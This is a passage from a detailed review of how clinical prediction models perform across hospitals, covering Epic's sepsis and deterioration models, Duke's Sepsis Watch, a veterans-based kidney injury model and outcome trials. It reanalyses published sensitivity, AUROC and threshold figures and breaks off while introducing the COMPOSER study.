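
According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A patient on chemotherapy, for example, may have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without sepsis. The sepsis rate can't be the direct cause, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is.

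The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC depends heavily on hospitals A and B. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of cancer, other illnesses and sepsis itself, which tend to occur together.

The overall estimate for the first version also comes mostly from these hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results into an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the results came from this network and two from Michigan.

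### Two county emergency departments in Houston

Harris Health, a county system in Houston, turned on the first version in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined all 145,885 adult visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. More than half of the patients were Hispanic, and at least a quarter were Black. An alert appeared only if the score reached 6 and someone opened the patient's chart, so some may have appeared well after the score crossed that threshold.

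The researchers report that the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours, but they left many sepsis cases out of that calculation. They found 5,433 cases of sepsis, and 2,253 of those patients had an alert at some point. In 550 cases, sepsis began within six hours after the alert. In the other 1,703, the alert came too early or too late, and the researchers counted those patients as not having sepsis. Counting them as septic patients whom the alert missed changes the results:

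| | As published | With all sepsis cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 3,730 | 5,433 |
| Alert in the six hours before sepsis | 550 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The figure of 550 is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the researchers write that 1,126 patients had an alert six hours or less before sepsis, which would make the sensitivity about 21%. They don't explain the difference.

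Over the whole stay, 41.5% of patients with sepsis had an alert, and 31.4% of patients with an alert had sepsis. These higher figures overstate how often the alerts gave warning, because about half of the alerts in septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that appeared at random, and concluded that its specificity and negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who don't have sepsis) were similar to the model's. This comparison is not very informative when sepsis is rare, because an alert that never appeared would have a specificity of 100% and a negative predictive value of about 96%. The positive predictive value is more informative, and was 7.6% for the model and 0.41% for the random alert.

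The researchers think that racial differences between Houston's patients and those in the training data probably contributed to the poor results, but they did not report the alert's accuracy by race, so their data don't test this. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis to develop the model. The first version did reasonably well in another emergency department that serves poor patients, where a study cited by Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.77.

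### The second Epic model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues audited the second version on 227,091 visits between August 2023 and March 2025. The data came from academic hospitals in Michigan and Oregon, six academic and community hospitals belonging to Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The audit included emergency patients who went home as well as those who stayed. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and used only scores from before a patient met the definition. To compare the sites, they found the threshold that caught 60% of cases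 at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

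The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version also depended less on doctors having already noticed the illness. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

One hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold, because the same threshold can catch a different share of sepsis cases at each. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, where the threshold had to be as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer. At the other three sites, it would have caught more than 60%,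 but with more false alarms than the table shows.

False alarms were common everywhere. Wong and colleagues also judged each score by whether sepsis began in the next 12 hours. By that standard, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Because the alerts were live, they may also have affected the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could help create a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the second version replaced the first, but the first version had already been producing alerts at all four sites, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions had.

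### Why the safety-net hospital had the highest AUROC

The result at MetroHealth was better than concerns about incomplete records at safety-net hospitals would suggest, most likely because its patients were easier to rank. Half of the MetroHealth patients without sepsis left within about five hours, compared with about 17 hours at Michigan and 24 at Oregon, so most of those at MetroHealth were probably emergency patients who went home.

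Sepsis also began in the emergency department more often at MetroHealth (60% of cases) than at Michigan (39%). Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, where sepsis tends to be more complicated.

Results from Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, support this explanation because they come from one model in one health system. Dutta and colleagues found that the model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC across whole visits varied much less between types of hospital: 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural.

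Performance can also vary with patients' age. In Tuttle and colleagues' study of three hospitals around Boston, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. About a third of older patients without sepsis had an alert. But age doesn't explain the ranking of the four health systems, since Oregon's patients were the youngest.

The number of scores per visit probably explains little of the gap. The program computed a median of 93 scores per visit at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth, and a patient counts as a false alarm if any score reaches the threshold, so Michigan's patients had more chances to be counted. But when Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis began within four hours, the gap was as large as before, with an AUROC of 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth.

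The model had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts there were correct. At 60% sensitivity, 20% of alerts were correct at MetroHealth and 26% at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The result comes from a single hospital that had tuned the model to its own patients, so it does not show that the model performs well on sparse records or would work at other safety-net hospitals.

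### Local tuning at every site

All four health systems tuned the second version on their own records before using it. Wong and colleagues tested four slightly different models, each at the health system whose records had been used to tune it. Their results can't show how well the model would work at a hospital that didn't tune it first.

Tuning did not remove the differences between sites. The AUROCs varied by 0.19 for the first version and by 0.10 for the second. The range may have narrowed because of tuning, the change from logistic regression to boosted trees, or both.

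Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without tuning on 31,951 visits to the three Tufts Medicine hospitals between August and October 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned sites. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. An untuned model can therefore rank patients fairly well at some hospitals. The researchers expected that tuning would have improved the results, but they did not run a tuned version on the same patients, so the benefit of tuning there is unknown.

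The question matters most for hospitals without the staff or data to tune a model. Those hospitals would also likely struggle to check whether the untuned version works.

### Missing early blood counts

Early in a visit, the second version depends on a complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Epic found in its own tests that scores from the first hour varied widely without a blood count, and it recommends discarding such scores. Wong and colleagues did so, which left them with no valid score for patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, so they excluded those patients.

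The published sensitivity of 60% therefore applies only to the remaining cases. As a share of all sepsis cases, it is

sensitivity among all cases = 0.60 × (1 − share of cases left out)

At Michigan, this gives 0.60 × 0.699, or about 42%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity among the remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
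| Sensitivity among all cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The calculation assumes that the excluded patients received no valid alert before sepsis began, which is true if a hospital discards their early scores. For Oregon and Emory, the sepsis rates before and after the exclusion imply that the researchers excluded somewhat fewer cases than they report, so the true figures there may be slightly higher.

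The loss may matter less to patients than it seems from these numbers, because many people who met the definition within an hour of arriving were probably so ill that staff already suspected an infection and would have learned little from an alert. But a hospital would still be wrong to expect the model to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

How quickly a blood count comes back depends partly on the hospital. Wong and colleagues mention differences in workflow, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. A patient could therefore get a usable score at one hospital while an identical patient at another gets none, which is a form of missingness shift. A hospital could estimate the problem before installing the model by checking how many of its past sepsis patients met the definition in the first hour without a blood count.

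The exclusions could also have affected the comparison of AUROCs. If patients who are clearly septic on arrival are the easiest to identify, Michigan lost more of its easy cases than the other sites did.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch in a community health system

Duke University developed Sepsis Watch from 14 months of its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015, and has used it since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in the order they arrive. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits in 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a nonprofit community system in Ohio. About 30% of Summa's patients had Medicaid and 5% had no insurance.

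An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, includes detailed results for Summa's four emergency departments, two at hospitals and two freestanding.

| Emergency department | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.6 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 20% |
| Barberton Hospital | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 19% |
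| Green (stands alone) | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 13% |
| Wadsworth (stands alone) | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 18% |

At Duke, the model's AUROC had been 0.882 on patients held back from training and 0.943 on later patients. The model therefore kept its accuracy in another state, more than four years after its training data ended and during the pandemic. One threshold gave similar sensitivity at all four Summa departments, whereas the thresholds for Epic's second version ranged from 14 to 37. But Summa's departments belong to one health system and probably share many practices. The four systems in the Epic audit had less in common, and each had tuned its own model.

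The result was good partly because the task was fairly easy. Valan and colleagues included only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where Epic's second version also does well. The AUROC was highest at the two freestanding emergency departments, where sepsis was least common and half of the patients left within about two and a half hours. Lyons and colleagues also found better results at hospitals with less sepsis, although an earlier version of Valan and colleagues' paper misreports them as finding the opposite.

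The definition of sepsis probably helped too. It required at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or an abnormal white cell count, plus a blood culture order and a sign of organ damage, such as low blood pressure or a lactate of 2 or more. Sepsis Watch uses vital signs and laboratory results as inputs, so part of its task was to predict whether some of its inputs would soon cross fixed limits. The first Epic model had a harder test at Michigan because Epic had developed it with one definition of sepsis and the researchers judged it by another.

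Valan and colleagues also excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity, as it does for Epic's model, though the size of the effect at Summa could be quite different.

The researchers emphasise that the model was trained on a diverse group of patients, about 30% of whom were Black. At Akron City Hospital, its AUROC was 0.911 for Black patients and 0.918 for white patients. The model therefore ranked patients about equally well within each group there, but the results do not establish that the diversity of the training data was the reason.

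Unlike the audits of Epic's models, this test used stored records, and no one at Summa saw the scores. Duke's developers ran the test with Cohere Med, a company to which some of them had licensed software. The result is good evidence that a sepsis model can move from an academic hospital to community emergency departments without retraining, but weaker evidence of how well the alerts would work in daily use.

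Existing results are a poor guide to how another sepsis model would perform. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, but estimated that a comparable model's AUROC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983.

### Three definitions of sepsis for the same patients

Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same Boston visits, and both the number of cases and the measured accuracy of Epic's second version changed with the definition. The positive predictive value in the table is an average over all possible thresholds.

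| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC, all visits | AUROC, admitted through the emergency department | Average positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on Medicare's | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| CDC surveillance rule | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

For the same model and patients, the AUROC varied by 0.09 across all visits depending on the definition used, almost as much as it varied between Michigan and MetroHealth. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it varied by 0.15. If two hospitals audit the same model with different definitions, their results may therefore differ even if their patients are similar.

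The hospital group had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest under the Medicare-based rule. That rule dates sepsis to when a patient has organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation. By then the model has usually had several hours of data, and the patient's measurements are clearly abnormal. The CDC's rule dates sepsis to much sooner after arrival, which leaves less time for warning signs to appear in the record. These differences probably explain much of the gap, although Dutta and colleagues did not test them separately.

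The model's average positive predictive value, by contrast, was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition identifies the most cases. An alert that appeared at random would have a positive predictive value equal to the sepsis rate. The model's average was about 13 times that rate under the Medicare-based rule, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the CDC's rule.

None of the three definitions is the single correct one. Sepsis-3 detects more infections than the CDC's rule, which requires a longer course of antibiotics, but it also includes more patients who turn out not to be infected. Many of the alerts would be false under any of the three definitions. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores so high that very few patients reached them.

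### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

How researchers count alerts can matter even more than how they define sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.86 for the untuned model comes from a patient-level analysis, which gives each visit one score. That score was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole visit for everyone else.

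The researchers also analyzed the same visits at the prediction level. For every hour from the second onward, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

| Analysis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
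| Patient level | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Suppose a patient's score passes 25 on Monday, falls back, and passes 25 again on Wednesday, five hours before sepsis begins. The patient-level analysis counts this as one success and leaves out Monday's alerts. The prediction-level analysis includes Monday's alerts as false alarms, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

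Tuttle and colleagues argue that patient-level results are biased in the model's favour because researchers choose which scores to use after they know when sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also had shorter visits (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

Bias explains only part of the drop from 0.86 to 0.62, because the two analyses also measure different things. The first measures how well the model identifies visits that will involve sepsis, in a group that includes many short visits by people who are not very ill. The second measures how well it identifies, among patients still in hospital at a given hour, those who will soon develop sepsis. This is harder once the healthier patients have gone home.

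Other prediction-level results for the second version are much better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next eight hours, using the Sepsis-3 definition. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. The results probably also differ because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their visits, while the other two teams appear to have combined predictions from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were most common in the first two hours. When researchers combine all hours, a model can gain accuracy just by giving higher scores to new arrivals.

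Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after the first one to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. For example, if an alert at 9:00 mutes the program until 17:00 and sepsis begins at 18:00, the first alert counts as false because it comes nine hours before sepsis, while the muted alerts after 10:00 would have counted as correct. The 9:00 alert might still have helped if it led the nurse to watch the patient more closely for the rest of the day.

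## Audits of other models in use

NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, has checked two of the models in its record system for bias, one that predicts urgent visits for asthma and one that predicts unplanned readmissions. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, compared false negative rates between patients grouped by race or ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest gaps were between racial and ethnic groups for the asthma model and between insurance groups for the readmission model.

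The team tried two remedies that don't require retraining the model. Threshold adjustment gives each group its own alert threshold. Suppose a threshold of 30 catches 60 of every 100 readmissions among privately insured patients but only 45 of every 100 among uninsured patients. Lowering the threshold for uninsured patients to 24 might catch 58, with more false alarms in that group. The other remedy, reject option classification, changes decisions based on a patient's group, but only for patients whose scores are near the threshold.

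Mackin and colleagues wanted to bring every gap below 5 points while reducing accuracy by less than 10% and changing the alert rate by less than 20%. Threshold adjustment met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not.

Separate thresholds spread the missed cases more evenly across groups, but they don't improve how the model ranks patients within a group or show why the gap exists. A man who usually gets his asthma treated elsewhere may have a low score because his record is thin, and lowering the threshold doesn't add the missing visits to his record. The false negative rate can also leave out some failures. If a hospital system counts only readmissions to its own hospitals, it won't count a patient readmitted elsewhere as a missed case.

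Similar gaps exist outside New York. *Developing and applying the BE-FAIR equity framework* tested a hospitalisation prediction model on 114,311 people. The model's calibration differed by race, and its predicted risks were lower for African American, Hispanic and Asian American patients than for white patients. If those risks are too low, using a single threshold will miss more of the patients in these groups who are later hospitalised.

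A single threshold can also suit one hospital better than another. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a model that predicts death within 60 days of admission at three New York hospitals. The researchers chose a threshold at which 75% of flagged patients died, but at the Brooklyn hospital 92% did. The higher figure means the threshold was too strict for Brooklyn, where a lower one could have identified more dying patients and still met the 75% target.

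### Epic's other models

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside tests than the company had reported. Patel and colleagues also reviewed tests of Epic's other models, and the shortfall varied widely:

| What the model predicts | Outside studies | Epic's AUROC | Average AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on a ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
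| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of these averages combine very different groups of patients. The readmission average includes a study of 467 patients sent home on intravenous antibiotics, where the AUROC was 0.51. Among general inpatients at three Duke hospitals, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic reported.

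The model that predicts death within a year had an AUROC of 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies of cancer patients. Cancer patients are harder to rank by risk because most are seriously ill. But even 0.82 is well below Epic's figure, so the choice of patients doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

Thresholds for this model also transferred poorly. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, a threshold of 45 flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who survived. Among the older adults in the Southeast, the same threshold flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived.

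### A kidney injury model built on veterans' records

In 2019 Google's AI company DeepMind used the records of about 700,000 American veterans to develop a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Because 94% of the veterans were men, other researchers doubted that it would work as well for women. DeepMind had not released the model, and the veterans' hospitals had not put it into use, so a Michigan team built an approximation. The team first published this work in 2022, and *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes it.

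The team trained gradient-boosted trees on veterans' hospital stays from 2016 and 2017, then tested them on other veterans and on 99,248 stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. All the data came from stored records. The team then used other Michigan patients to add 10 trees to the original 160. The table shows AUROCs for both versions. Stage 2 means that creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has at least doubled, and stage 3 that it has tripled or reached a fixed high threshold.

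| Kidney injury predicted | Patients | Veterans, original | Veterans, extended | Michigan, original | Michigan, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Women | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Any | Men | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.844 | 0.849 |
| Stage 2 or worse | Women | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.650 | 0.814 |
| Stage 2 or worse | Men | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.662 | 0.824 |
| Stage 3 or worse | Women | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.763 | 0.855 |
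| Stage 3 or worse | Men | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.886 |

For kidney injury of any stage, the original model ranked patients by risk slightly more accurately in Michigan than among veterans. For injury of stage 2 or higher, it did much worse in Michigan, in both sexes. Testing the model only on injury of any stage would have missed this drop.

One input, central venous pressure, was unavailable at Michigan, so the researchers left all the variables based on it blank. They also identified existing illnesses from records of the year before admission for veterans, but from records of the current stay for Michigan patients. The Michigan diagnoses may therefore have given the model information from after discharge. The study doesn't show how much either difference affected the results.

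The gap between the sexes was largest for stage 3. Adding ten trees cut it from 0.064 to 0.030 at Michigan, but it grew slightly among veterans. To test whether differences between the women themselves could explain this, Cao sampled Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in average age and in rates of white race, chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model's AUROC in this sample was 0.856, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for female veterans. Cao concludes that differences in care are the likelier explanation. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao says more cautiously that patient characteristics weren't the only reason.

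The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Only 94 women in the veterans' dataset went on to stage 3, so the test set, a fifth of the data, probably contained about 20 of them. The matching covered only four characteristics, and one of them, heart failure, came from different kinds of record at the two places. The study also did not identify which aspect of care was responsible, which might have been treatment or how often doctors checked women's creatinine.

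Among the veterans' hospitals, the AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985. The average hospital contributed fewer than 500 test patients, so some of the extremes were probably due to chance.

Other kidney models have varied in how well they transfer between hospitals. In a study of about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals, *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2020), a model developed at one centre had similarly high accuracy at the others. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data* describes models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium, with a version tuned for each of three hospitals. These versions worked about as well on live data as on stored records, but performance fell severely when researchers applied one hospital's model to another's patients.

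That study also reported clinicians' opinions of the live kidney alerts. In 134 responses at one hospital, clinicians called the prediction useful in 34% and a false alarm in 28%. In the other 38%, they already knew about the risk. Many of these alerts would count as successes in accuracy figures.

### Six deterioration scores at seven hospitals

Staff use deterioration scores to identify patients on ordinary wards who may soon need intensive care or die. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's version, the Deterioration Index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024).

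Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at the Yale New Haven Health System in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. The system has two major academic hospitals, three community teaching hospitals and two non-teaching community hospitals. They tested how well each score predicted death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. The table gives the AUROCs of four of them. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a points system that staff can work out without a computer, and the other three are commercial products.

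| Hospital | Median age | Moved to intensive care | Epic | Rothman Index | NEWS | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 65 | 1.3% | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
| E | 66 | 2.9% | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.885 |
| A | 64 | 3.3% | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.903 |
| G | 61 | 4.1% | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.894 |
| C | 66 | 4.5% | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.881 |
| D | 72 | 5.1% | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.871 |
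| F | 73 | 5.5% | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.866 |

Epic's index, like Epic's first sepsis model, was less accurate at hospitals where more patients had the outcome. Its AUROC had a correlation of about −0.9 with the share of patients moved to intensive care, but with only seven hospitals, this could have several causes. Hospitals D and F had the oldest patients, who may be harder to rank by risk. Local policy on moving patients to intensive care may also contribute.

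All the scores did worse at F than at B, so the difference can't be due only to a flaw in one model. NEWS dropped by 0.086, Epic's index by 0.129 and the Rothman Index by 0.135. The larger drops suggest that something in the latter two models, perhaps inputs that staff recorded differently, made them less suited to F. eCART uses gradient-boosted trees and dozens of additional inputs but dropped by only 0.065, so more complex models don't necessarily lose more.

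The choice of score would have affected how many false alarms staff received and how much warning they had. At thresholds that caught about half of the cases, 17.3% of high readings were correct for eCART, 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for Epic's index. At higher thresholds, the median warning before deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for Epic's index, counting missed cases as zero.

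The comparison wasn't entirely even because the hospitals' systems had computed the Epic and Rothman scores live, whereas the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from stored records. Clinicians may have acted on the live scores, and their actions could have changed patients' outcomes. At four hospitals, emergency response nurses received alerts on mobile devices, but results were similar at hospitals with and without these alerts, which makes a large effect less likely. The article describes no local tuning of any score and doesn't report how many inputs were missing at each hospital.

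Edelson is also affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Two studies at other academic centres, Michigan and Vanderbilt, found that Epic's index did better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the emergency response team as deterioration, which could have favoured Epic's index if staff made those calls because of its scores.

In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) tested the index on 13,737 patients in varied hospitals and found that it performed worse for some demographic groups.

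### Results by kind of hospital

Three of the tests in Patel and colleagues' review took place at public hospital systems that serve many poor patients:

| Hospital system | Epic model | AUROC | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurley Medical Center, Flint | Deterioration | 0.83 | 0.83 at the University of Michigan |
| Denver Health | Readmission | 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.76 at Duke's hospitals |
| JPS Health Network, Fort Worth | Missed appointments | 0.58 | 0.65 in patients with HIV in Chicago |

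These results don't show that models consistently perform worse at safety-net hospitals. Only the appointment model performed very badly, and it also performed poorly in Chicago. The sepsis audits found a high AUROC at MetroHealth but weak results in Houston. Each of these safety-net systems tested a different model, or used a different outcome or method, so nobody can separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the model. An AUROC for a whole hospital could also hide gaps like those between groups in New York.

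Much of the evidence, including the studies at Yale and Duke, comes from private nonprofit hospitals. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* used stored records from 22 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit group, and six hospitals in Illinois. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested eCART on stored and live data at 21 hospitals outside the systems where they had developed it, though AgileMD was involved.

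No for-profit chain appears among the institutions in Patel and colleagues' review, partly because the review covers only Epic's models and most for-profit hospitals get theirs elsewhere. HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit chain, has its own sepsis algorithm, for example.

These audits also include few small or rural hospitals. The two non-teaching hospitals at Yale New Haven belong to a large academic system, as do the two critical access hospitals in the Boston sepsis study, so neither pair represents independent rural hospitals. An independent rural hospital would also find it harder to tune a model. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for tuning the second version of its sepsis model. A hospital with 7,000 visits a year would need five years of records, and the oldest might reflect tests and habits its staff had since abandoned.

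## Trials and before-and-after studies of patient outcomes

An alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to do something useful that they would not have done anyway. A less accurate model can therefore do more good than a more accurate one. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with sepsis:

| | Hospital with the weaker model | Hospital with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
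| An alert appears | 40 | 80 |
| It appears before staff suspect sepsis | 20 | 40 |
| Staff respond to it | 16 (80%) | 6 (15%) |

The weaker model leads to earlier treatment for 16 patients and the stronger one for 6. Real response rates can be as low as 15%. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the alerts Duke used for deteriorating patients before Sepsis Watch wore staff out without improving outcomes. Duke therefore sent the Sepsis Watch alerts to its rapid response nurses, who phoned the emergency doctors about every high-risk patient.

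Most research on clinical prediction models measures only their accuracy. Of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three measured patient outcomes or treatment once the alerts were in use.

### The first Epic alert at MetroHealth

The first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan but did well in a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested it in the emergency department there in late 2019 and reported the results in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*.

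The hospital spent more than a year preparing. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (2021), Tarabichi reports that it first ran the model for nine months without showing anyone the scores. Among patients with a suspected infection, a threshold of 5 identified 89.5% of those who died or spent three days in intensive care. In 53.6% of cases, the alert came before antibiotics, so it could have sped up treatment.

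The trial divided patients into two groups by the last digit of an internal patient number. If a patient in the first group reached the threshold, an alert appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a notification. For the second group, the program recorded the alert but showed it to nobody.

| | Alert visible (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
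| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |
| Died within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the differences in deaths could be due to chance.

The pharmacists probably contributed to the improvement. The median time between a doctor's order for antibiotics and the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and a prediction alone can't make a drug arrive faster once it has been ordered. The trial had no group with the alert but no pharmacist, so it can't separate the two effects.

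Tarabichi gives several reasons why the results look better than those from other hospitals. MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department and judged it against a different definition of sepsis. Most importantly, the trial measured how much the alert helped doctors, whereas the Michigan audit measured only the accuracy of the scores. The trial took place in one department, so it could not compare effects between hospitals. Hospital Healthcare reports that the researchers wanted further studies of whether their approach would work elsewhere.

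### COMPOSER at a safety-net and a specialist hospital

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared two kinds of hospital in San Diego. They followed patients with sepsis in two University of California emergency departments, one at an urban safety-net hospital and the other at an academic hospital that takes the most complex cases. In December 2022 both departments began using COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses when a patient may develop sepsis within four hours. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts with "Will notify MD immediately".

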